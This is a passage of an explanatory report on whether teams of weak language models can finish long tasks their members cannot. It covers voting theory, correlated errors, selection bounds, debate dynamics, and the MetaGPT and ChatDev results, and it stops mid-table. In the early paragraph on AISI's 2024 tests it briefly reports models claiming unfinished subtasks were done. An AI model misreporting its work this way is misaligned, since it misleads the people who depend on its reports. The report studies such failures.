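# Whether many coordinated weak language models can act as one competent agent

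## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Several copies of one language model, or several different models, can work as a group by taking roles such as planner, programmer and reviewer, exchanging messages and delivering one joint result. The question is whether such a group can complete a long task that none of its members could complete alone. Researchers disagree about the answer. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) criticized the field for lacking a principled way to tell when a group helps, how many members it needs, or whether it beats a single model.

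Early government tests show where the idea comes from. In May 2024, Britain's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute, or AISI, in 2025) tested leading models on short and long software tasks. Two of the models finished 20 to 40 percent of the tasks that take a human expert less than an hour. They finished none of the tasks that take an expert more than four hours, and in some cases 20, despite five runs at each. But the failures looked fixable. The models made good plans, then tested their work too little or did not correct early mistakes, and sometimes they reported unfinished subtasks as done.

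A manager whose staff failed like this would probably add more people. The equivalent for a model that fails a day-long programming task on every attempt is to run fifty copies of it, with one as the planner, forty as coders and nine as reviewers. Most of the mistakes on AISI's list are the kind a reviewer ought to catch, but the reviewer is the same model as the coder and may overlook the same things.

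### Agents, teams and scaffolds

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a command or searching the web, receives the result, and chooses again. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent by four parts: the model that does the reasoning, the tool calls it can make, its memory, and the rule that turns the history so far into the next action. The ordinary software around the model (prompts, routing, memory, tools, stopping rules) is called the scaffold, or harness.

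A team, which the literature mostly calls a "multi-agent system", is two or more model instances that pass messages or results to one another while working on one task. An instance is one running copy with its own record of the conversation, so fifty copies of one model make a team of fifty. Kim and colleagues count a model that rereads and corrects its own work as a single agent, because everything still happens in one decision loop. A single loop has the advantage that every step can draw on the full history, while team members must condense what they know into messages and lose some of it.

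### Long tasks and the competence floor

A long-horizon task consists of many steps that depend on one another, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. A large amount of work does not by itself make a task long-horizon. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, measures tasks by the time a human expert needs. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* excludes work that splits easily into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a hundred independent renamings in a codebase with a database migration, which has fewer stages but in which each stage depends on the one before.

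Errors compound over long tasks. In an example from Peng and colleagues, an agent that makes each of four repairs correctly 80 percent of the time completes all four only 41 percent of the time, even if it has no special weakness at long work. If it completes all four only 10 percent of the time, something else is also lowering its success rate. Its earlier edits may have made the later ones harder. They cite ChainSWE, a test built from chains of software faults, as an example of this. Agents fixed 58.9 percent of the faults when they started each repair from a correct codebase, and 36.5 percent when they had to build on their own previous changes.

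The competence floor for a kind of task is the level of general ability below which a model working alone as an agent almost never finishes such a task. In this report, a weak model is one below the floor for the task it is given. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) illustrates such a floor. The models of early 2025 succeeded almost every time on tasks that take people under four minutes, but less than 10 percent of the time on tasks that take people more than about four hours.

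Task length only roughly separates the tasks a model can do from those it can't. METR's "time horizon" is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and for GPT-5 it was about 2 hours 17 minutes. That success rate is an average over tasks with very different results. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent only on the rest.

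A model can fall below the floor because it lacks a skill that some step requires, or because it can do every step but makes a mistake somewhere along the way. At 99 percent reliability per step, a model completes a chain of a thousand steps correctly only about once in 23,000 tries, so both kinds of model appear to fail every time. A team is much more likely to fix occasional mistakes than to make up for a missing skill.

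A third possibility is that the model was never below the floor and the experimenters gave it a poor scaffold. *Mingbird* (2026), which describes a scaffold for small models on laptops, reports that the open model gemma4:e2b scored 0.821 with that scaffold and 0.271 with the best rival scaffold, on the same tasks and machine. Under the rival scaffolds, the model mostly failed by giving up or never starting, rather than by getting things wrong. *ClawsBench* (2026) reports a similar result for larger models doing simulated office work. They completed 0 to 8 percent of tasks without operating instructions and 39 to 63 percent with them. The paper calls the low scores an "information floor, not a capability floor".

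However, better scaffolding has limits. In *Three Roles, One Model* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) completed about twice as many tasks when a scaffold had it play three roles, but it still failed most of the hardest ones.

### Three claims about what a team adds

People who say that "teams work" may mean any of three things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

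The most modest claim is that a team makes fewer slips on steps its members can already do. For example, the earlier agent, which gets each repair right 80 percent of the time, could work with a reviewer that catches half of the faulty repairs and never rejects a good one. If the agent then fixes whatever the reviewer catches, each repair succeeds 90 percent of the time, and all four succeed 66 percent of the time instead of 41. To support this claim, experimenters would show that the members usually manage each step when tested on it separately, and that the team finishes the whole chain more often than a single agent does. The single agent should get the same budget of tokens, calls or money, which is called an equal-compute comparison, because otherwise the result may show only that more computation helps.

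A different claim is that a team picks the best of several attempts. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes coverage from the selector. Coverage is the chance that at least one attempt is correct. The selector is the method that picks one, such as a vote, a judging model, a test suite or a proof checker. More attempts raise coverage, but they don't make a correct attempt easier to recognise. They also don't help with a blind spot, which is a case where the models can't produce a correct attempt however many times they try.

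A team score above a typical member's but no higher than coverage, the share of questions that at least one member answers correctly, is evidence of better choice. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports such a result on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. Four models averaged 17.6 percent, the better of two team set-ups reached 36.0 percent, and coverage was 47.5 percent. Because its score was below coverage, the team could double the average without any ability its members lacked.

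The strongest claim is that a team can do what no member could do in any number of attempts. Beating the best member is too easy a test of this, since different members may solve different problems. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, in which the team must beat a hypothetical perfect picker, which selects the right answer whenever any member produced it independently. A team of three different models averaged 66.7 percent on five sets of maths and physics problems, compared with 59.0 percent for the picker. On one competition problem, all three models started with wrong answers. o3-mini had the key idea but miscounted, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count, Claude Sonnet 4 checked the correction, and the team got the right answer.

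That is evidence that members complete each other's reasoning, but it is weaker evidence for the fifty copies. When Pappu and colleagues ran the same strategies with three copies of o3-mini, the average was 56.0 percent, below the picker's score. The problems were also exam questions, not long tasks. The picker could choose only from the members' individual answers, and a member that failed a problem once might well have solved it on the tenth try, so Pappu and colleagues confine their conclusion to the samples they observed.

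No finite number of failures proves that a model's chance of success is zero. A model that solves a task 45 percent of the time will still fail five times in a row about once in twenty. A hundred straight failures are still consistent with a success rate of around 3 percent, and at that rate fifty independent attempts contain at least one success 78 percent of the time. So a team of fifty could "solve" a task that its members had failed a hundred times, through coverage and a good selector alone. Evidence for the boldest claim would need a particular step that every member fails hundreds of times, even in a good scaffold. The team would then have to complete that step repeatedly, and more often than the same number of separate attempts would.

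### Four ways to arrange a team

Kim and colleagues classify teams by which members communicate with each other. In the simplest arrangement, called independent, all fifty copies attempt the whole task without seeing each other's work, and the scaffold combines the results, usually by a vote. Self-consistency, the most basic version, samples one model several times and takes the most common answer. A vote helps only to the extent that the members make different mistakes. When they are wrong on the same items (correlated errors), the majority is wrong too. Voting also requires answers that match exactly, so it works for a number but not for fifty versions of a large program.

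In a centralized team, an orchestrator makes the plan, hands out subtasks and assembles the result, while sub-agents each carry out a subtask. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple example in which an orchestrator directs a web searcher, a coder and a file reader. These three never communicate with one another, and only the orchestrator reads the shared notes. All the work can therefore be checked at the orchestrator, but a bad plan there ruins the whole task.

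Peer-to-peer teams, which Kim and colleagues call decentralized, have no chief. In a debate, the best-known form, each member answers, reads the others' answers and revises its own, usually over several rounds. A member can learn of a mistake this way, or be talked out of a correct answer. Pappu and colleagues show a debate on a chemistry problem in which the majority started out wrong, the one correct member gave way, and the team agreed unanimously on a wrong answer.

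Hybrid teams have an orchestrator but also let members message each other directly. The fifty-copy proposal would most likely be a hybrid, with a planner assigning the modules and each coder debating the details directly with a reviewer.

### Why small does not mean below the floor

A small model may be good enough alone, though many experiments in this field use small models and present the result as a success for teamwork among weak ones. Żywot and colleagues tested a team built on an 8-billion-parameter model on GAIA, a set of questions that call for web search and other tools. The team scored 23.0 percent, the same as a single model four times the size with the same kinds of tools. But the small model alone, with tools and step-by-step reasoning switched on, scored 21.8 percent, nearly as high as the team.

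The floor is fixed, and models are improving past it. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5 percent of hour-long software tasks in tests by the British institute AISI, whose *Frontier AI Trends Report* later put the figure above 40 percent. GPT-5, with a time horizon of just over two hours, joined METR's list in August 2025. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Cheap models have improved too. GPT-5.4 nano, sold as a small model, fixes two thirds of the real software faults in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt. That is a different test from AISI's, but work of this kind was beyond the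 largest models of 2023. A team of such models that repairs software in 2026 is therefore not a team of weak models, even if it is labelled as one.

The largest models are also weak for some tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 projects that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, including writing a C compiler and rebuilding the server-management system Kubernetes in another programming language. None of 13 combinations of model and scaffold, including ones with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, succeeded in more than 30 percent of attempts. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which includes the newer GPT-6 Astra, finds that models make substantial progress on long tasks but fail to finish most of them. Anyone who claims that weak models succeeded as a team therefore has to show that the same model, working alone in a decent scaffold, almost never finishes the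 same task.

This question matters to lawmakers because one way to regulate AI is a per-model compute cap, a legal limit on the computation used to train any one model, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). Such a cap rests on the assumption that a model trained with less computation will lack the minimum ability needed for the tasks that worry lawmakers. Running fifty copies of a permitted model takes no further training, only inference compute, the computation spent on running a finished model. The cap does not count inference compute. If teamwork only reduces mistakes and improves choices, a regulator can get a fair idea of what a team could do by repeatedly testing one permitted model on the separate steps. If teamwork produces abilities that no member has, tests on single models will miss the danger, and a cap on each model's training will not contain it.

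## What probability theory says about voting and selection

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how much a group can gain by voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* says his theorem assumes a majority vote between two options. It also assumes that the members are competent, meaning each is right more than half the time, and independent, meaning one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

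If three members are each independently right 60 percent of the time, all three are right in 21.6 percent of cases (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) and exactly two are right in another 43.2 percent, so their majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. More generally, if each of K members is right with probability p, exactly j of them are right with probability C(K, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(K − j), where C(K, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of K. Adding this up for every j above K/2 gives the majority's accuracy. Eleven members at 60 percent reach about 75 percent, and 101 members reach about 98 percent.

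If each member is right 40 percent of the time, the same calculation gives a majority vote about a 25 percent chance of being right with eleven members and 2 percent with 101. When members are right less than half the time, adding more makes the majority less accurate, so the best committee has one member.

With more than two options, a vote can succeed even if each member is wrong most of the time, because the wrong votes can be split among several answers. The right answer only needs more votes than any single wrong one. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) shows that if the right answer's chance of getting each vote is at least d higher than any other answer's, K independent votes among A options go wrong with probability at most (A − 1) × e^(−Kd²/2). With ten options and a lead of 20 percentage points, 300 votes pick the right answer at least 97 percent of the time.

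But p, the chance that a model answers correctly, varies from question to question, and a benchmark average hides that variation. Suppose a model averages 60 percent because it is right 90 percent of the time on half the questions and 30 percent of the time on the other half. A majority vote of eleven raises accuracy to almost 100 percent on the easy half and lowers it to about 8 percent on the hard half. The committee averages 54 percent, which is worse than a single member.

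Real models roughly fit this description. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, prove that as a team of identical models grows, its accuracy under voting approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. They tested 13 open models in teams of up to 30. On grade-school maths problems, a single agent scored 34.3 percent on average and a vote of five scored 34.1 percent, although at least one of thirty agents was right on 54.4 percent of the problems. Their prompts asked for the answer before the reasoning, which probably made the votes more alike than if each agent had reasoned first. Still, their formula predicted the voting results to within half a percentage point on average.

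### Correlated errors and the effective number of votes

Copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so they break the premise of independence. Statisticians measure this with the correlation r between two members' errors. It is 0 when one member's mistake is no guide to the other's and 1 when they always fail together. K members with correlation r are worth about

K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

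independent votes. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Each member's private noise shrinks as more members join, but the noise they share does not. A hundred voters with a correlation of 0.3 count as 100 / 30.7, or about three. A thousand also count as about three, because the number can never exceed 1/r.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured a correlation of 0.49 among 16 samples from one 8-billion-parameter model on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options. At that correlation, fifty samples are equivalent to about two independent votes.

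The formula is exact for averages but only approximate for majority votes, and it doesn't show when voting will reduce accuracy. In the example of the model that is right 90 percent of the time on half the questions and 30 percent on the rest, r is 0.375, so eleven members count as 2.3 votes. That suggests a small gain, but voting lowers accuracy by six percentage points. The members don't communicate, and their answers are correlated only because some questions are harder than others.

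Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first leaderboard, against 13 percent by chance, and 60 percent of the time on the second, against 33 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs.

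These percentages are not values of r, so they can't go into the formula. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that raw agreement also depends on how many options a question has and how tempting the wrong ones are. If one wrong option is especially tempting, even quite different models will choose it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and also did a related two-option task. The average correlation was between 0.33 and 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. On the main dataset, the panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached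 about 94 percent. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time. On the other two datasets, the best member beat the panel. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

This study counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But models also make the same mistakes on questions where the answer is less a matter of opinion. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and several Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions, and all four models tested were wrong on six of them. The models often gave these shared wrong answers confidently. The sample is small and the analysis exploratory.

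*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes a more encouraging case, in which software classifies speakers at city council meetings. Its three classifiers used the same underlying model but received different inputs. Between 24 and 30 percent of each classifier's errors were made by that classifier alone, and a majority vote was right 87.7 percent of the time, more often than any single classifier. The input a member receives can apparently matter as much as the model it uses.

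Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) prove a revised jury theorem that does not assume full independence. In it, large groups do better than small ones but are still fallible. That seems a fair upper limit on what to expect from a vote among fifty copies of a model.

### Coverage, identifiability and the error over many steps

A vote also discards right answers that only a minority holds. On the grade-school problems, at least one of the thirty agents was right far more often than the vote was. To use those answers, a team needs a selector that examines the content of the attempts.

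Sunkaraneni and colleagues model a long task mathematically as a chain of states, such as successive versions of a codebase. A useful action brings the work closer to completion without making completion impossible, and the task takes at most L useful actions to finish. At each step, the models produce k proposals for the next action. A critic judges each proposal m times, and a single rejection removes it. A comparator then judges every pair of remaining proposals n times, and the majority decides each pair. The proposal that wins the most pairs becomes the next action.

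Each step needs at least one useful proposal, a condition called coverage. If each of k proposals is useful with probability α, independently of the others, the probability that none is useful is (1 − α)^k. For a model whose proposals are useful 20 percent of the time, a set of twenty contains no useful proposal about once in 87 tries.

The step also needs identifiability, the paper's term for evidence that lets the selector tell good proposals from bad ones. Drawing more samples does not supply it. Suppose 99 of 100 possible actions are fine and one is fatal, and a model proposes all of them equally often. Coverage is nearly perfect, but the proposals look the same whichever action is fatal. A comparator would have to prefer action 7 to action 8 if 8 is fatal, and 8 to 7 if 7 is fatal. It has the same information in both cases, so its chance of being right can't exceed one half in both.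 The team therefore runs a 1 percent risk at every step however many samples it draws, which makes a fatal choice almost certain over a thousand steps.

The missing evidence has to come from another source, such as running the code, checking a proof or asking a reviewer who knows something relevant, but it can be quite weak. Suppose each comparison independently picks the better of two proposals with probability ½ + σ. As in Condorcet's vote, with comparisons in place of jurors, the majority of n comparisons is wrong with probability at most e^(−2nσ²). At 55 percent accuracy, the majority of 101 comparisons picks the better proposal about 84 percent of the time, and the majority of 1,001 does so more than 99.9 percent of the time.

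Much of the argument assumes that the comparator has its small advantage on every pair of a good and a bad proposal, and that its repeated judgments are independent once the pair is fixed. If a model reliably prefers the more elegant of two patches and that patch is wrong, a thousand repeated comparisons will still favor it. Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured average advantages of 0.04 to 0.09 in one of their software tests, but the average can be positive even if the comparator chooses the good proposal less than half the time on many pairs.

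Stricter review doesn't necessarily make a team better, because critics that reject more bad proposals can also reject more good ones. If each critic call rejects a bad proposal with probability β, the proposal survives m calls with probability (1 − β)^m. With β at 0.3, about 3 percent of bad proposals survive ten calls. But if each call also rejects a good proposal 2 percent of the time, ten calls can reject up to 20 percent of good proposals.

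Assuming critics that never reject good work, Sunkaraneni and colleagues combine everything into one bound:

chance of failure ≤ L × [B + R + k² × e^(−βm − 2nσ²)]

R is the chance that no useful proposal turns up although the model could have produced one, and it shrinks towards zero as k grows. The last term covers mistakes in selection, where k² overestimates the number of pairs that could go wrong. B is the chance of meeting a blind spot. The whole bracket is multiplied by L because the team can fail at each of the L steps. The steps need not be independent. An early choice may make later ones harder, provided the chance of error at each state the team actually reaches is no larger than the value of the bracket.

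Suppose a task has a thousand steps, the model proposes a useful action half the time and has no blind spots, and there are no critics. If the comparator is right 60 percent of the time, the bound shows that twenty proposals per step and 881 comparisons per pair, or about 167,000 comparisons per step, are enough to keep the total failure rate below 1 percent. If the comparator is right 80 percent of the time, 99 comparisons per pair are enough.

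The bound is conservative, so a real team could probably manage with far fewer calls. It still establishes that the number of calls per step grows slowly with the length of the task. Doubling the task to two thousand steps adds about one proposal per step and a few dozen comparisons per pair. For steps with short answers, some rules need fewer calls, such as sampling until one answer leads by a fixed number of votes, and experiments on very long tasks rely on one of these rules.

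More proposals reduce R and more judging reduces the selection term, but neither affects B. B is also multiplied by L, so a blind-spot rate of one in a thousand makes the bound worthless over a thousand steps. Adding a different model may help, because a mixed team is blind only where all its members are. If two models each have blind spots on 10 percent of cases, the pair may have blind spots on anywhere from none to 10 percent, depending on how much they overlap. No number of failed attempts proves that a blind spot exists, so Sunkaraneni and colleagues treat the share of cases that still fail after k attempts only as an upper limit on B.

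A reliable test of the finished product doesn't solve the problem of choosing along the way either. The paper's example is a logic circuit with many switches. Checking whether a complete setting of the switches turns the output on is quick, but deciding whether any setting with the first switch off can do so is NP-complete. This means that a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of other problems, including many with none known. A team building a large program may be in the same position, because it has to choose a design that can pass the test suite before there is a finished program to test.

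### What the members can gain by talking

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a limit on what discussion among members can add. If every member starts with the same evidence, or if their private material contains nothing relevant beyond what they share, then the transcript of their discussion contains no information about the right answer beyond what is in the shared evidence. An ideal reader of that evidence would gain nothing by also reading the transcript. The proof applies the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing a signal cannot increase the information it contains about something else.

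Language models are not ideal readers. They have to work out what follows from the information they have, just as people have to work to derive the theorems of geometry even though the axioms are all they need. Discussion can be a way of doing this work. The proposition therefore does not imply that debate is worse than voting with the same resources, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi leaves that question to experiments.

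An experiment by Fortuna and Bertalanič shows that discussion can help by giving agents more computation. When agents read their teammates' answers and revised their own over two further rounds, accuracy on the grade-school problems rose by 26.5 points with one teammate and 26.6 with 29, so the 28 extra teammates made no measurable difference. Revising probably helped by giving a chance to reason to agents that had answered first and explained later. A single agent with five times the tokens gained 12.4 points, so extra length alone accounted for less than half of the improvement.

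Discussion can also do harm. Suppose that in each round a member who is wrong becomes right with probability a, and a member who is right becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of the members is right before the round, the expected change is

(1 − p)a − pb

which is negative whenever p is above a / (a + b). With a repair rate of 20 percent and a break rate of 10, the threshold is two thirds. Members who start at 50 percent rise to 55 in one round, and members who start at 80 fall to 76. Over many rounds both groups drift towards 67. This would explain why the same kind of debate could help weak members and hurt strong ones.

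The rates a and b are unlikely to be constant, because a lone dissenter faces more pressure than a member of an even split. To predict whether accuracy will rise, researchers also need to estimate the rates from separate data. If they estimate a and b from a set of transcripts and then compare the threshold with the accuracy in those same transcripts, they learn only whether accuracy went up, which they could have measured directly.

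In pure imitation, members sometimes copy a randomly chosen colleague regardless of who is right. The average member's accuracy doesn't change, but the answers become more alike until everyone agrees. After such a discussion, the eleven members at 60 percent whose vote was right 75 percent of the time would be unanimous and right only 60 percent of the time, so voting would no longer improve on a single member's answer.

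*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the effect of a discussion into parts that researchers can count. Suppose a group votes on 100 questions and gets 60 right. On 20 of the others, at least one member has the right answer but is outvoted, and on the remaining 20 nobody has it. If discussion then corrects 8 of the outvoted questions and 1 that nobody had right, but changes 6 correct answers to wrong ones, the net gain is 3. In the 8 outvoted cases, the group made a better choice among answers it already had. Only the 1 answer that nobody had at first could support the claim that teams create new abilities.

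### Split evidence, outside checkers and different errors

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi identifies three conditions under which communication can raise accuracy. The most direct is to give members different evidence. Suppose three people each hold one coin, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Knowing one or two of the coins doesn't help, but knowing all three gives the answer. A team can be in the same position when its members have read different files. They still have to tell each other the relevant facts, and in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test the agents mentioned all of theirs on only 6 percent of the questions.

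An outside checker, such as a test that runs the code, raises the accuracy threshold below which discussion helps. If the checker accepts 90 percent of the changes that correct an answer and 10 percent of those that spoil one, the repair rate falls from 20 percent to 18 percent and the break rate from 10 percent to 1 percent. The threshold then rises from 67 to about 95 percent, so discussion would help almost any team. A single agent could use the same checker, so a fair comparison has to give it one.

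When members make different errors, r falls and the number of effective votes rises. Mixing models has produced modest results, although this condition looks like the easiest to meet. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined two small models from different makers, the correlation fell by 0.175 and the accuracy of the vote rose by 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixed teams beat their average member but not their best one on maths and knowledge questions. On rough numerical estimates, however, a team of five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters outperformed all its members.

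Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* (2016) that independence and competence are in tension for human voters. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate language models shared more of their errors, which suggests a similar tension. Anyone assembling a team from the best available models may therefore be choosing the ones that add the least to each other.

### What the theory leaves open

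This mathematics implies that a team could finish a long task that its members almost never finish alone, if the members can do every step some of the time and the selector is better than chance at every step. The theory can't predict how often the members and the selector will be right at each step of a real task. Sunkaraneni and colleagues mostly tested selection among finished answers, so their experiments leave the multi-step part of their argument largely untested.

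The theory also assumes that someone has already divided the task into steps that are small enough for the members and in an order that completes it. For a database migration, a weak model may be unable to write that plan. If so, extra votes on the later steps won't fix the planning failure.

The theorems about selection don't require a team. One model in an ordinary scaffold could write the proposals, criticise them and compare them in separate calls, with no roles or conversation. Experiments are needed to tell whether planners, coders and reviewers that talk to one another achieve more for the same money.

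## Teams with job roles: MetaGPT and ChatDev

MetaGPT and ChatDev, two of the best-known attempts to build such a team, appeared in the summer of 2023. Each uses a language model as the staff of a small software company that turns a short request into a program. The original results are demonstrations by the systems' developers, reported in 2023 papers that conferences published in 2024. Independent tests came later.

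### How MetaGPT writes a program

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) defines five roles: product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and tester. A role is a prompt that gives the model a name, a goal, some constraints and sometimes tools. Each role must hand over its work in a fixed format, because information gets distorted when models simply chat, as in a game of telephone.

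MetaGPT's worked example starts from a one-line request for a Python drawing app. The product manager turns this into a requirements document with goals, user stories, a comparison with rival products and a list of features. The architect decides which files the program needs, what classes and functions go into them, and in what order these call each other. The project manager makes each file a separate task. An engineer writes the files, including a short one that lets the user pick a color, and the tester writes automated tests for that file.

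The requirements document printed in the example describes a different program, a meter that reads the color under the mouse pointer, so the walkthrough probably mixes two runs. The tester's file also lacks the line that would load the color picker, so its checks would end in errors if run as printed. Even with that line, they would confirm only that the picker stores a color, not that the user can draw.

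The roles post their documents to a shared message pool, and each role subscribes to the kinds of document it needs. The architect, for example, waits for the requirements document and can mostly ignore the tester. A role starts work once everything it depends on has arrived. The scaffold fixes the order of work in advance, so MetaGPT is more like an assembly line than a team with an orchestrator.

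In early versions of MetaGPT, the agents reviewed code only by reading it, and they missed errors. Hong and colleagues then let the engineer agent write tests and run the code. If a test fails, the engineer compares the error with the requirements, the design and its own earlier code, and tries again, up to three times.

### How ChatDev's conversations work

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) relies on conversation instead of formal documents. It divides the work into design, coding and testing, and these into five subtasks. Two roles handle each subtask. One gives instructions and the other carries them out until they agree on a result. For example, in code review, a reviewer points out problems and a programmer fixes them. Later, a tester points out problems based on the error messages from running the program, and the programmer fixes those too.

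A conversation stops when two revisions in a row leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds. Only the agreed results go on to the next phase. This keeps prompts short, but later roles can't see the discussion behind an earlier decision.

Qian and colleagues noticed that when an instruction was vague, the programmer often wrote incomplete or broken code, such as empty functions or calls to a library it hadn't imported. In their remedy, called "communicative dehallucination", the programmer swaps roles with the instructor before answering and asks for the missing detail, such as the exact name of a library and the class it needs. The instructor replies, the programmer makes that one change, and they move on to the next problem.

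### The original results

Hong and colleagues tested MetaGPT on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises. With GPT-4 as the model, MetaGPT solved 85.9 percent of them on the first attempt. They compared this with the 67 percent reported for GPT-4 alone in OpenAI's technical report.

Most of that gap has little to do with teamwork. In an appendix, Hong and colleagues called GPT-4 directly and got 72.4 percent. When they also used a simple text pattern to extract the code from its replies, the score rose to 81.2 percent. Running the code and feeding back the errors raised MetaGPT's score by 4.2 points, so without this loop it would have scored 81.7 percent. The roles and documents appear to have added about half a point. But writing a single short function is a weak test of them, because such a small task has little need for separate roles such as an architect.

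A better test is SoftwareDev, which MetaGPT's builders created. It contains 70 requests for small programs, and they compared systems on seven of them, including five games such as Snake and 2048. Human graders scored each program from 1 (doesn't work) to 4 (flawless). MetaGPT averaged 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25. MetaGPT's programs needed an average of 0.83 human corrections each, and ChatDev's needed 2.5. Three other agent frameworks scored 1 on every task.

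Qian and colleagues got the opposite ranking. They ran ChatDev, MetaGPT and GPT-Engineer on GPT-3.5, with requests from a collection of 1,200. GPT-Engineer is a single agent that writes the whole program in one step. ChatDev's programs ran 88 percent of the time, MetaGPT's 41 percent and GPT-Engineer's 36 percent. ChatDev scored 0.395 for overall quality on a scale from 0 to 1, MetaGPT 0.152 and GPT-Engineer 0.142. ChatDev used about three times as many tokens as GPT-Engineer.

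That quality score multiplies three numbers: the share of programs without placeholder code, the share that run, and a measure of how similar the text of the code is to the request. None of these measures whether the program does what the user asked for. However, human judges preferred ChatDev's programs in 90 percent of comparisons with GPT-Engineer and 88 percent with MetaGPT. But each framework won clearly in tests run by its own builders, which used different models and measures, so we can't tell from the two papers which is better.

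### What removing the parts cost

Both papers also report ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much it contributed. The ablations are more informative than the comparisons between rival frameworks.

Hong and colleagues tested MetaGPT on two tasks with some of its roles removed. An engineer working alone scored 1.0 out of 4, and its programs needed 10 human corrections. Adding a product manager raised the score to 2.0, and then adding an architect raised it to 2.5. With a project manager added, the team scored 4.0, needed 2.5 corrections, and cost about 50 percent more than the engineer alone.

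This is the most impressive result in either paper, but it is weak evidence that a team can do what one member cannot. It covers only two tasks, and the lone engineer looks like an unusually poor baseline. GPT-Engineer, also a single agent, produced running programs about a third of the time with the weaker GPT-3.5, though on other tasks. The lone engineer also had no requirements document or design. Hong and colleagues did not test a single agent that writes both documents before it starts to code, so the experiment can't separate the value of planning from the value of having several agents.

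Without the loop that runs the code, MetaGPT's score on the seven programs fell only from 3.75 to 3.67, but the number of human corrections rose from 0.83 to 2.25.

In ChatDev, removing the questions about missing detail lowered quality from 0.395 to 0.309. Stopping after the first draft of the code lowered it to 0.251. Deleting the role descriptions from the prompts lowered quality the most, to 0.221, and reduced the share of programs that ran from 88 to 58 percent.

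The version without roles still held all the same conversations, although Qian and colleagues take the last result as a sign of how much cooperation matters. Removing the roles took away the advice in their descriptions. A programmer told to prefer graphical interfaces built them, while one without that instruction wrote command-line programs. A "careful reviewer for bug detection" found more bugs than a reviewer with no description. Advice like this could go into a single agent's prompt.

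Small changes to a prompt can have large effects even when a model works alone. When Hong and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to reply only with Python code, its HumanEval score rose from 35.7 to 57.7 percent.

In ChatDev's testing phase, 46 percent of the errors were missing modules, often because the programmer agent had forgotten an import. In code review, the most common complaint was that a function was still empty. These are mistakes on steps that GPT-3.5 can do, and a second look or an error message is enough to correct them.

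### Weaker models and later retests

Hong and colleagues tested MetaGPT with GPT-4 and two weaker models on five SoftwareDev tasks. GPT-4 scored 3.8 out of 4, GPT-3.5 scored 2.8, and DeepSeek Coder, an open model with 33 billion parameters, scored 1.4. If each task received one whole-number grade, an average of 1.4 means that at least three of the five programs didn't work at all. The roles and documents were the same for all three models, so this structure did not make up for a weaker model. The experiment didn't include solo runs, so it can't show whether working as a team helped the weaker models.

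Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *E2EDev*. They wrote out what 46 small web applications should do and built 703 automatic tests that click and type as a user would. They then ran both frameworks on six models and compared them with one plain call to the same model. The table shows the percentage of requirements that the programs fully met.

| Model | One plain call | GPT-Engineer | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
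|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.7 | 53.8 | 44.7 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 50.8 | 42.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.8 | 42.1 | 33.2 | 0.0 |
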